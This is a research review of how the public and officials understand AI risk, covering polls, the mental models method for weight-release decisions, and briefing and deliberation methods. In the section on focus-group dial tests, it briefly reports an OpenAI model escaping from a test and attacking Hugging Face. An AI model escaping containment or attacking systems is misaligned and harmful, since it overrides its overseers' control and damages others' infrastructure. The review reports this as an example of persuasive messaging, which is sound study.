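#### Polarisation among the well informed

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found a more troubling pattern when they surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters et al., 2012). Participants took a science quiz, solved 14 math problems and rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered questions about their values, such as whether the government should limit individual choices for the good of society.

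People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about the climate. If ignorance explained low concern, they should have been more worried. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that people who worried less answered 12.6 of 22 quiz questions correctly on average, and people who worried more answered 12.3.

Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with slightly less concern in the first group (a correlation of −0.12) and slightly more in the second (0.08), so the gap was widest among people who knew most. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

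They attribute this to personal incentives. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends or standing at work. People therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, and knowledgeable people are better at finding arguments for it. The survey results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the survey measured each person only once. The two correlations are also small, and most of the gap between the groups existed regardless of how much people knew.

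*Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research in which well-informed government officials held more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, but their beliefs were more divided by party on some issues.

#### A replication that failed

Kahan also tested the explanation with an experiment that became very influential. Participants saw a table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of task:

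| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The correct method is to compare the shares in the last column, which participants had to calculate themselves, and it leads to the conclusion that gun control reduces crime. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 instead and concludes that gun control increases crime. In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers did better than others when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't.

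Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People showed a political bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But skill with numbers helped almost equally whether the answer suited them (estimated effect 0.111) or not (0.110). Other attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed results.

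This result is good news for educators, because better reasoning made people more accurate even on divisive subjects. It does not refute the 2012 survey, which measured opinions about a familiar controversy rather than the ability to read a new table. Together, the studies suggest that teaching people to interpret evidence can improve their answers to a specific question without bringing their broader opinions closer together.

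### Education that fits the evidence

Most of the case for risk education doesn't depend on changing attitudes, so these findings don't weaken it. People can have a right to be told about a risk whatever they then think of AI. A hospital can install updates faster without its managers becoming more worried, and an official can learn an emergency procedure without changing party. The findings do weaken the argument that informed voters will restrain companies, since it requires knowledge to change what people support.

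Public education should focus on specific release decisions. A general course on how AI works is unlikely to change anyone's view of a particular release. Explaining what a model can do, who could misuse it and which safeguards remain helps people judge that release.

Timing and the choice of speaker also matter. Kahan and colleagues recommend using speakers from different communities and making proposals that people with different values can accept, so that people can accept the evidence without siding against their own group. This is easier before opinion on a subject divides along party lines. For AI it may already be getting harder, since some of the president's allies blame one company for the government's concern.

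Educators could also try to teach people to judge how well they interpret evidence. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view after seeing evidence on climate change, and 8.76% did so after seeing evidence on nanotechnology. People with better insight into their own interpretation were less likely to become more extreme. The study doesn't show that this insight can be taught, but an educator could easily test that by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then showing them whether they were right.

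Finally, educators should decide in advance what would count as success. Those who aim to make people more worried, or less, will be tempted to leave out inconvenient facts. It would be better to test understanding, since people who disagree about AI could all pass. For example, a voter could be asked to explain why downloaded weights cannot be recalled, or an official to say who has the authority to pause a release.

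## What the public and officials need to understand

Knowledge can improve a release decision only if it could change someone's choice. Consider a legislator voting on a bill that would require an outside test before a developer publishes a model's weights. The legislator might vote differently after learning that nobody can take back the weights once people have downloaded them, but probably not after learning how a neural network stores information.

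This test leaves out people's right to know about a risk. It also needs care, because a fact given without context can change a choice for the worse. A voter who hears that a new model can break into computers, but not that people can already download similar models, may support a delay that achieves little.

### The mental models method

Risk researchers can find out which facts an audience needs by comparing experts' mental models of a risk with other people's. A mental model is the set of ideas a person uses to understand a hazard and predict what it will do. *Risk Communication* (2002), by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, describes the method. Earlier approaches, according to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, assumed that an audience knew nothing about a risk and needed only numerical estimates of it.

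The method has five steps:

1. Experts draw an influence diagram, which shows the factors that affect the outcome and uses arrows to show which factor influences which.
2. Researchers interview members of the audience, with open questions, about how they think the risk works.
3. A questionnaire for a larger sample measures how common each belief is.
4. The researchers compare these beliefs with the diagram and write material about the gaps that matter for the decision.
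5. They test the draft on members of the audience and revise it.

The interviews are important because experts are poor at guessing what people believe. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. People assumed that it contaminated a home for a long time, like toxic waste, when they could readily fix the problem. A leaflet that described only the danger might have convinced them that there was nothing they could do. In Kenya, food-safety experts did not know that shoppers avoided disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant, so the experts' own diagram left this out.

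People's beliefs about the cause of a problem may affect which policies they support. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policy they preferred. This is only a correlation, and some people may choose a cause that suits the policy they already want.

The method is harder to use for frontier models because experts disagree about some of the arrows. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt the method to public decisions about emerging technologies. One precaution is to mark the disputed arrows instead of leaving them out. Another is to include the developer's critics among the experts, since a diagram drawn only by the developer's staff might omit people who bear the risk.

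### One decision, step by step

Suppose a developer has hosted the imagined hacking model for three months and now wants to publish its weights. A state legislature is considering a bill that would require an outside tester to train a copy to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, before the developer could publish them. The audience is the legislators' staff, who have to decide whether to recommend the bill.

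The researchers begin by asking some of the staff what options they have, which might include paying for software repairs instead. Security experts then draw a diagram showing that the harm from attacks depends on how many attackers can use the model, how much it helps them beyond the tools they already have, and how many flaws remain unrepaired. Publishing the weights lets more attackers use the model without filters, but the new model adds less harm if people can already download similar ones. The diagram also has to include benefits, such as letting hospitals run the model on their own machines.

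The next step is to interview 20 or 30 staff. A good opening question is "What happens after a company publishes an AI model?", because asking whether the company can recall the model would reveal that recall is an issue. Some staff might assume that a company can repair a published model the way it updates a phone. Someone from a rural district might mention that a contractor installs the local water utility's updates twice a year, and the experts could add this to their diagram.

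The researchers then send a questionnaire to 200 staff. To find out which gaps matter, they give randomly chosen groups a one-sentence correction before asking for a recommendation, and compare their answers with those of staff who did not get it. The results in the table are invented, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Gap in understanding | Staff who have it | Of these, share who change their recommendation when corrected | Share of all staff |
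|---|---|---|---|
| Think the developer can recall downloaded weights | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Think a passed test proves a model is safe | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Do not know that similar models are already available | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Do not know that the model works by predicting words | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |

The most common gap in staff's knowledge is the least worth covering in the briefing. The corrections also affect support for the bill in different ways. Staff who learn that publication is permanent will tend to favour the bill, while those who learn that similar models are already available will tend to see less need for it. A briefing that covered only the permanence of weights and the limits of tests could therefore be accurate but one-sided.

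The draft can compare released model weights to photos posted online. Most people know that deleting a photo from their own page does not delete the copies others have saved, and the same is true of weights. The researchers ask a few staff to read the draft and say whatever comes to mind. If someone reads "passed an outside test" and says "so it's safe", the draft's wording needs more work.

All this could take months, but Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general release nine weeks after announcing its restricted release. It would be better to do the interviews in advance for a type of decision, such as publishing weights, and add the facts about a particular model later.

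### Seven kinds of understanding

For release decisions in general, a short list of things seems to pass the test:

- **What current models can do, and how fast that changes.** A hospital manager who thinks that only experts can write exploits has little reason to install updates within days. A legislator who knows that models improve within months might add a date by which the legislature must review the law.
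- **The difference between hosted access and published weights.** A promise to release now and fix problems later may be acceptable for a hosted model. For published weights the developer cannot keep it.
- **What a safety test can and cannot show.** People who think a passed test proves safety may be satisfied with a law that requires only testing. Those who know that tests miss rare failures have a reason to want monitoring and a power to pause as well.
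- **How much risk a release adds to the existing risk.** This affects whether a delay is worth its cost, and whether the money would do more good if it paid for repairs.
- **How long a restriction can last.** A water utility that expects attackers to have an equivalent model in six months should start preparing now. One that believes the restriction is permanent may do nothing.
- **Who gains and who bears the risk.** If large companies get early access while small utilities face the same attackers, a legislator might make help for the utilities a condition of supporting the programme.
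- **How far experts disagree, and about what.** If they disagree about whether a danger exists, there is a good case for a step that can be reversed. If they disagree only about when it will arrive, preparation makes sense either way.

The list leaves out how language models work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) argues that everyone should at least know that AI generates answers instead of retrieving them and can confidently produce nonsense. This is useful for people who rely on chatbots, because it could lead them to check answers, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

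Nobody needs all seven in equal detail.

| Audience | Choices it faces | What it most needs to understand | What it can leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Which rules and politicians to support; how to protect its own accounts | That published weights are permanent; that tests can miss dangers; who gains and who bears the risk | Test scores and methods |
| Legislator | Whether to require tests or delays; who may pause a release, and for how long | The same, plus added risk, the pace of change and the main disputes among experts | The design of particular tests |
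| Regulator | Whether the evidence about one model is good enough | All seven, with full test results and a comparison with available models | How much risk society should accept |
| Defender of a critical system | What to repair first; whether to apply for early access | What attackers can do now, and when they will be able to do more | Most disputes about distant risks |

The public needs little technical detail to judge how much risk is acceptable. Defenders need the earliest and most specific information, because someone with one afternoon a week to install updates has to know which ones matter most.

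### What people know

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI. As Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *What do Americans think AI is?*, 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. About three in ten named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. These answers don't measure how well people understand AI. People who picture a chat window may find it hard to imagine a model that works for hours inside a company's network.

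Measured knowledge of AI is much lower than self-reported knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. If there were only two possible answers, guessing would have produced a score of about 50%. If people could also answer "not sure", that would lower the average without showing that they were misinformed. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents, but daily users scored only 49% on average. Using AI every day seems to make people feel more knowledgeable without teaching them much.

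The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in August 2025. According to Mishra's analysis of the survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% knew that a chatbot produces an answer by guessing which words should come next. Another 45% wrongly chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", though some of them may have been describing what they had seen, since many chatbots do search the web.

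Questions that use jargon can make people look more ignorant than they are. In the same survey, only 51% could say what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", the industry's term for making things up. Yet in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some people evidently know that AI makes mistakes without knowing the term. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used realistic scenarios with 960 Americans, who raised a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. Anyone who tests understanding of release decisions should therefore describe a situation and ask what could happen next.

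None of these results shows whether people know that a developer cannot recall published weights, that passing a test does not prove a model is safe, or that open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. No published study seems to have measured this, so claims about how well the public understands these points are guesses.

### What people worry about and whom they trust

Public attitudes to AI are much better documented than public knowledge of it. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% gave almost the same answer (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, the figure was 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

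The Pew and AP-NORC figures differ more than they appear to, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results gave one of its three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's February poll and about 66% did in AP-NORC's September poll. Both polls found that a majority thinks AI is moving too fast, but they don't show whether that majority has grown.

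Polls on excitement and concern vary even more. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether they were "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks". Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 56% were more concerned and 18% more excited. In March, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) covered a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which 40% were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. Letting people answer "both" should reduce the share who choose excitement, so that option can't explain why the share was more than twice as high in Fathom's survey. The samples or the rest of the wording must have made a difference too.

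It may be better to ask people about the benefits and risks of language models separately. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the potential benefits and 70% felt concerned about the risks. At least 47% must have felt both, and a question that made them choose one would have hidden this.

In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The word "potentially" makes this easy to agree with, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Explaining a release decision in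 terms of misuse therefore addresses the more common worry.

Public trust in both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate them is low. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's survey, about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Companies and officials who explain a release therefore face a sceptical audience, which is another reason to let independent testers present the evidence.

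Partisanship affects some of these attitudes. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. The change of president probably explains this, since facts about AI are unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions. Yet majorities of both parties, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, wanted strict regulation.

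### Support for testing and delay

Americans support caution in almost every version of the question. The table below adds a Fox News survey of registered voters, which Balara (2025) reported in December.

| Survey | What it asked about | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Requiring independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
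| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |
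| Rutgers, July–August 2026, 5,154 adults | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

Support ranges from 59% to 86%, partly because the proposals differ and partly because pollsters described them differently. The alternative offered can affect support more than the proposal itself does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation. When the same respondents chose between the ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote a figure from this survey that favors their side.

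The institute also described the standards attractively, saying they would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for illegal acts. Its respondents came from panels that people choose to join. It found that concern rises steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, which looks odd beside Pew's better sample, where adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. The two surveys asked different questions, but the institute's exact percentages still deserve some caution.

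More people want companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar preference that month. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that the poll did not show which goal people would put first. The Fox News poll made people choose between the two, and far more chose caution.

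These questions still leave out most of what makes a release decision difficult. "Even if it slows down AI development" describes the drawback only in the abstract. Survey researchers would learn more by describing a model that helps hospitals find security flaws, estimating how many attacks it might also enable, and asking whether to release it now, in three months or only to vetted users. Half the sample could first read that a competitor already offers a similar model. If their answers hardly differed from the other half's, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available would be a poor topic for public education, however much it matters to regulators.

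Public opinion on AI regulation also changed little during a period full of news about model releases. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. Between the two surveys, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and the US government forced the company to suspend Fable 5, though some people answered the second survey before that dispute ended. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. People may respond more to a data centre near their home than to a dispute over who can use a model.

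Many respondents to the spring survey did not know who should lead on regulating AI, a choice that decides who could pause a release. While 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, 33% were unsure.

### What experts and officials think

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, though people often exaggerate the gap by comparing answers to different questions. For example, daily.dev's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares the 56% of AI experts who expect AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years with the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned. A closer comparison is the 16% of adults in Pew's February survey who expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the same period. The gap is still wide, but some people who are more concerned than excited also expect AI to do good.

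*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of security specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from 30 April to 15 July. More than half of the 111 respondents thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Many also worried about defenders with few resources, such as water systems, rural power companies and towns. The group was experienced but small, and it was not a random sample of officials.

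70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop biological weapons. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, because the people she talks to who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree less about this. A legislator who hears that "experts agree" should therefore ask which experts, since security officials may know more about who wants such weapons, while laboratory scientists may know more about how hard they are to make.

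Most evidence on legislators and their staff concerns what they do and say. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consulting firm Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score the public statements of every member of Congress. Few members had said anything that took human-level AI seriously, and there was no clear party divide. The author calls such scoring noisy, and a politician may understand a subject without talking about it.

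Interviews suggest that many congressional offices lack AI expertise. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, describes staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Companies often supply the missing knowledge through briefings. Hammond's institute trains such staff, so he has an interest in the problem, but his account is plausible. State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 when the article was published, and few offices can have a specialist for each.

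An April 2026 account from the Office of Rep. Dave Min shows how widely legislators' attention is spread. At one House roundtable, members raised concerns about faked pornographic images, military AI that might refuse to take lethal action, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. These concerns are legitimate, but knowing about them would not help a member decide who should be able to pause a release.

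A survey that already reaches 2,060 officials could easily include a few factual questions, such as whether a developer can disable a model that people have downloaded, whether federal law requires approval before a release, and which agency the official would call if a restricted model leaked. The answers would show whether officials need an explanation of the technology, the law or their own emergency procedures.

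## Ways of informing the public and officials, and what they achieve

Developers, governments and campaigners put a lot of effort into informing people about AI risk. Most of them count what they delivered, such as reports or meetings. There is far less evidence on whether anyone understood more afterwards or made a different decision.

### Published documents

A system card takes a developer little work beyond the testing it has already done. Anyone can download it, but the readers are mostly specialists. A security researcher can use the hacking scores in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, but a hospital manager would need someone to turn them into advice, such as installing updates within days instead of weeks. The card also contains no estimate of how much harm misuse would cause.

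Risk reports cover a company's models and practices as a whole, so they are more useful for judging the company than one release. The company also decides what to remove. For example, Anthropic removed the details of one informative incident from its August 2026 report.

Outside experts don't have that conflict of interest, but their reports aren't timed to model releases. More than 100 of them, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. A legislator can use it to check whether a company's claim fits the wider evidence. But it came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it does not recommend particular policies. The UK's AISI publishes trend reports on how quickly abilities such as hacking improve across many models. These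 help a security team plan for next year, but they don't show whether a new model is safe to release.

A developer could make its documents more useful by putting one page in plain language at the front, explaining what new things the model can do, who has access, which similar models are available and what each group of readers should do now.

### Messages to the public

Researchers can randomly assign people to read different messages, so the evidence here is better than for most other methods.

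A common worry is that dramatic warnings distract people from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Depending on the experiment, they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

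Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the 0.12 increase was not significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

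Reading a few alarming headlines therefore doesn't seem to crowd out a person's other concerns. Institutions with limited staff may react differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like descriptions of AI, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and kept the 97 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. After reading, these participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm hardly changed. The study was inconclusive on whether they worried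 more about losing control of AI.

This part of the study only compared answers before and after reading, and the questions about testing changed in between. The lower confidence in testing is also hard to interpret. It would be an improvement for people who had thought a passed test proves a model is safe, but anyone who concluded that tests are useless might oppose a good law that requires them.

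In the main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people neutral texts that either described AI in human terms or did not. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, so someone drafting a warning should probably focus on the facts before the style.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 also changed opinions. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions from a moderator and the audience for about 48. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question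 in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The first group also gained the most confidence in their answers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the comparison leaves out about half of them, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Even without these problems, a higher estimate would show that the talk was persuasive, not that the audience understood the subject better. A survey could test understanding by asking people to give the best argument on each side.

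#### What makes a warning believable

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they heard a message. In July 2026 they heard a script citing warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and catastrophic risk now seemed much more plausible to them.

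Engagious gives no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the story. The result is still plausible, because listeners can check the details of an incident but have to take a chief executive's warning on trust. Participants also supported the six regulations in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not need to convince people that AI could destroy humanity.

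Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that public concern rises when messages focus on harms closer to everyday life, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, and that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action. But messages that raise concern may have little to do with whether a model should be released. For example, worrying about a chatbot's effect on teenagers won't help a voter decide whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that can hack.

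Having people write about a distant risk can also make it feel real. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that asked participants about their lives and began a story in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day. Participants continued the story while the system suggested phrases. They felt 0.38 standard deviations closer to the risk than people who read an expert's scenario, and their support for satellite security was 0.54 standard deviations higher. In a similar experiment on science funding, the effect on closeness was almost the same, but the effect on support was only 0.16 standard deviations.

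The method might suit risks that few people have experienced, such as an AI-assisted attack on a town's water supply. It could also make a very unlikely event seem more likely than it is, so anyone who uses it should tell participants how likely the event is.

#### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) analysed data from several countries and ran six more studies. They found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more willing to use AI, the opposite of what respondents in four surveys had expected. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not explain this, but people with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical.

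The finding in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) gives developers that sell to the public a commercial reason not to explain their models too well. The paper also raises the concern that emphasising AI's "magic" could attract customers who overestimate what it can do. But willingness to use a chatbot is different from opinions about a model release, so the finding doesn't predict how a lesson on published weights would affect anyone's vote.

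Researchers have tested few messages of that kind. An ongoing trial in the AEA RCT Registry compares six short lessons about generative AI, covering subjects such as skills, jobs, bias and privacy. Researchers could easily test a lesson on whether a developer can withdraw a model's weights after release the same way. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50, so testing a message on 400 people at that rate would cost $6,600 plus fees.

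### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In a citizens' assembly, organisers recruit a varied group of people partly by lottery, teach them about a subject and ask them to agree on proposals. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey participants before and after they discuss a subject, and participants don't need to agree. In both, people spend far more time learning about the subject than they would reading a headline.

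EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, then drew participants from the volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population.

| Group | People | University-level education | On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) |
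|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Only about one in ten people who received a letter answered it, and one in forty volunteered. The weighted draw partly corrected for education and politics but could not correct for interest in AI. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had discouraged people who felt they knew too little.

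Participants spent the first day learning about AI and the remaining days choosing issues and writing proposals. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, help for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. The release of powerful models was not one of their five themes, although 81% of those surveyed beforehand had been very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking. Organisers who want advice on releasing a model would need to ask for it directly.

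Deliberative forums are much more informative when they have a control group, which helps organisers tell whether the discussion or recent news changed people's views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively.

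After discussions at an earlier forum on chatbots, the views of chatbot users and non-users generally grew closer, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10. These ratings show that participants valued the event, but not whether they learned accurate information.

The questions a sponsor chooses can also determine what a forum achieves. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum in which Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies consulted 503 people in India and the United States. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Both presuppose that the agents will be available. A developer that wants advice on a release should ask a question that allows participants to advise against it.

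Citizens' assemblies are slow to organise, and a model's restricted release may last only weeks. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a University of Edinburgh report that favours a standing assembly for the UK. Members of such an assembly could set general limits in advance, such as how much risk they would accept for faster software repairs, and meet again when a particular model approached those limits.

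*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a quicker substitute for joining a discussion, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for their views with other agents. In the experiment, 746 people each tried having an agent represent them, joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, and giving their views to a single AI model. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and joining the discussion. Agents could also discuss confidential evidence that a company cannot show the public.

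Having agents represent people in discussions has two drawbacks for release decisions. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence if the person it represented told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so people who know how to instruct an agent would have an advantage. Participants also changed their own views less when an agent represented them than when they joined the discussion. Agents may therefore be a reasonable way to consult people, but they are less effective for educating them than direct participation.

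### Demonstrations, courses and briefings for officials

A demonstration lets an official watch a model do something, such as find a flaw in a copy of a water utility's software. It takes an hour and requires no reading, but the demonstrator decides what the official sees.

Letting people try a model may not teach them about risk. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that direct exposure to generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and made them more positive about the technology. An official who spends an hour with a helpful chatbot might react the same way. A demonstration about a release should include the dangerous ability, an attempt that fails, and the same task on a model that is already available. Without that last comparison, the official cannot judge what the new model adds.

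Courses can cover more, and they give staff someone to call later. Stanford University has run a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. But a few days of teaching soon goes out of date, and staff often change jobs. A technical fellow who works inside an office can explain a new system card on the day it appears. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place such fellows in Washington. However, each fellow helps only one office at a time, and may have worked for, or hope to join, a company that the office oversees. Programmes should therefore publish their funding and their fellows' interests.

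If a programme has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could ask the same factual questions of the offices that got a fellow and those that did not.

Short meetings reach more officials. Researchers at the University of Oxford spent months preparing a script of under five minutes for an event in the UK Parliament, but few conversations kept to it, Wymes (2026) reports in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*. Someone briefing a politician needs to know the subject well enough to start with the politician's own question.

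#### ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published unusually detailed figures on its briefings. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 introductory meetings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. The sample was 42% members of the House of Commons, 35% members of the House of Lords, and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The briefers explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asked each politician to support a public statement calling for binding regulation.

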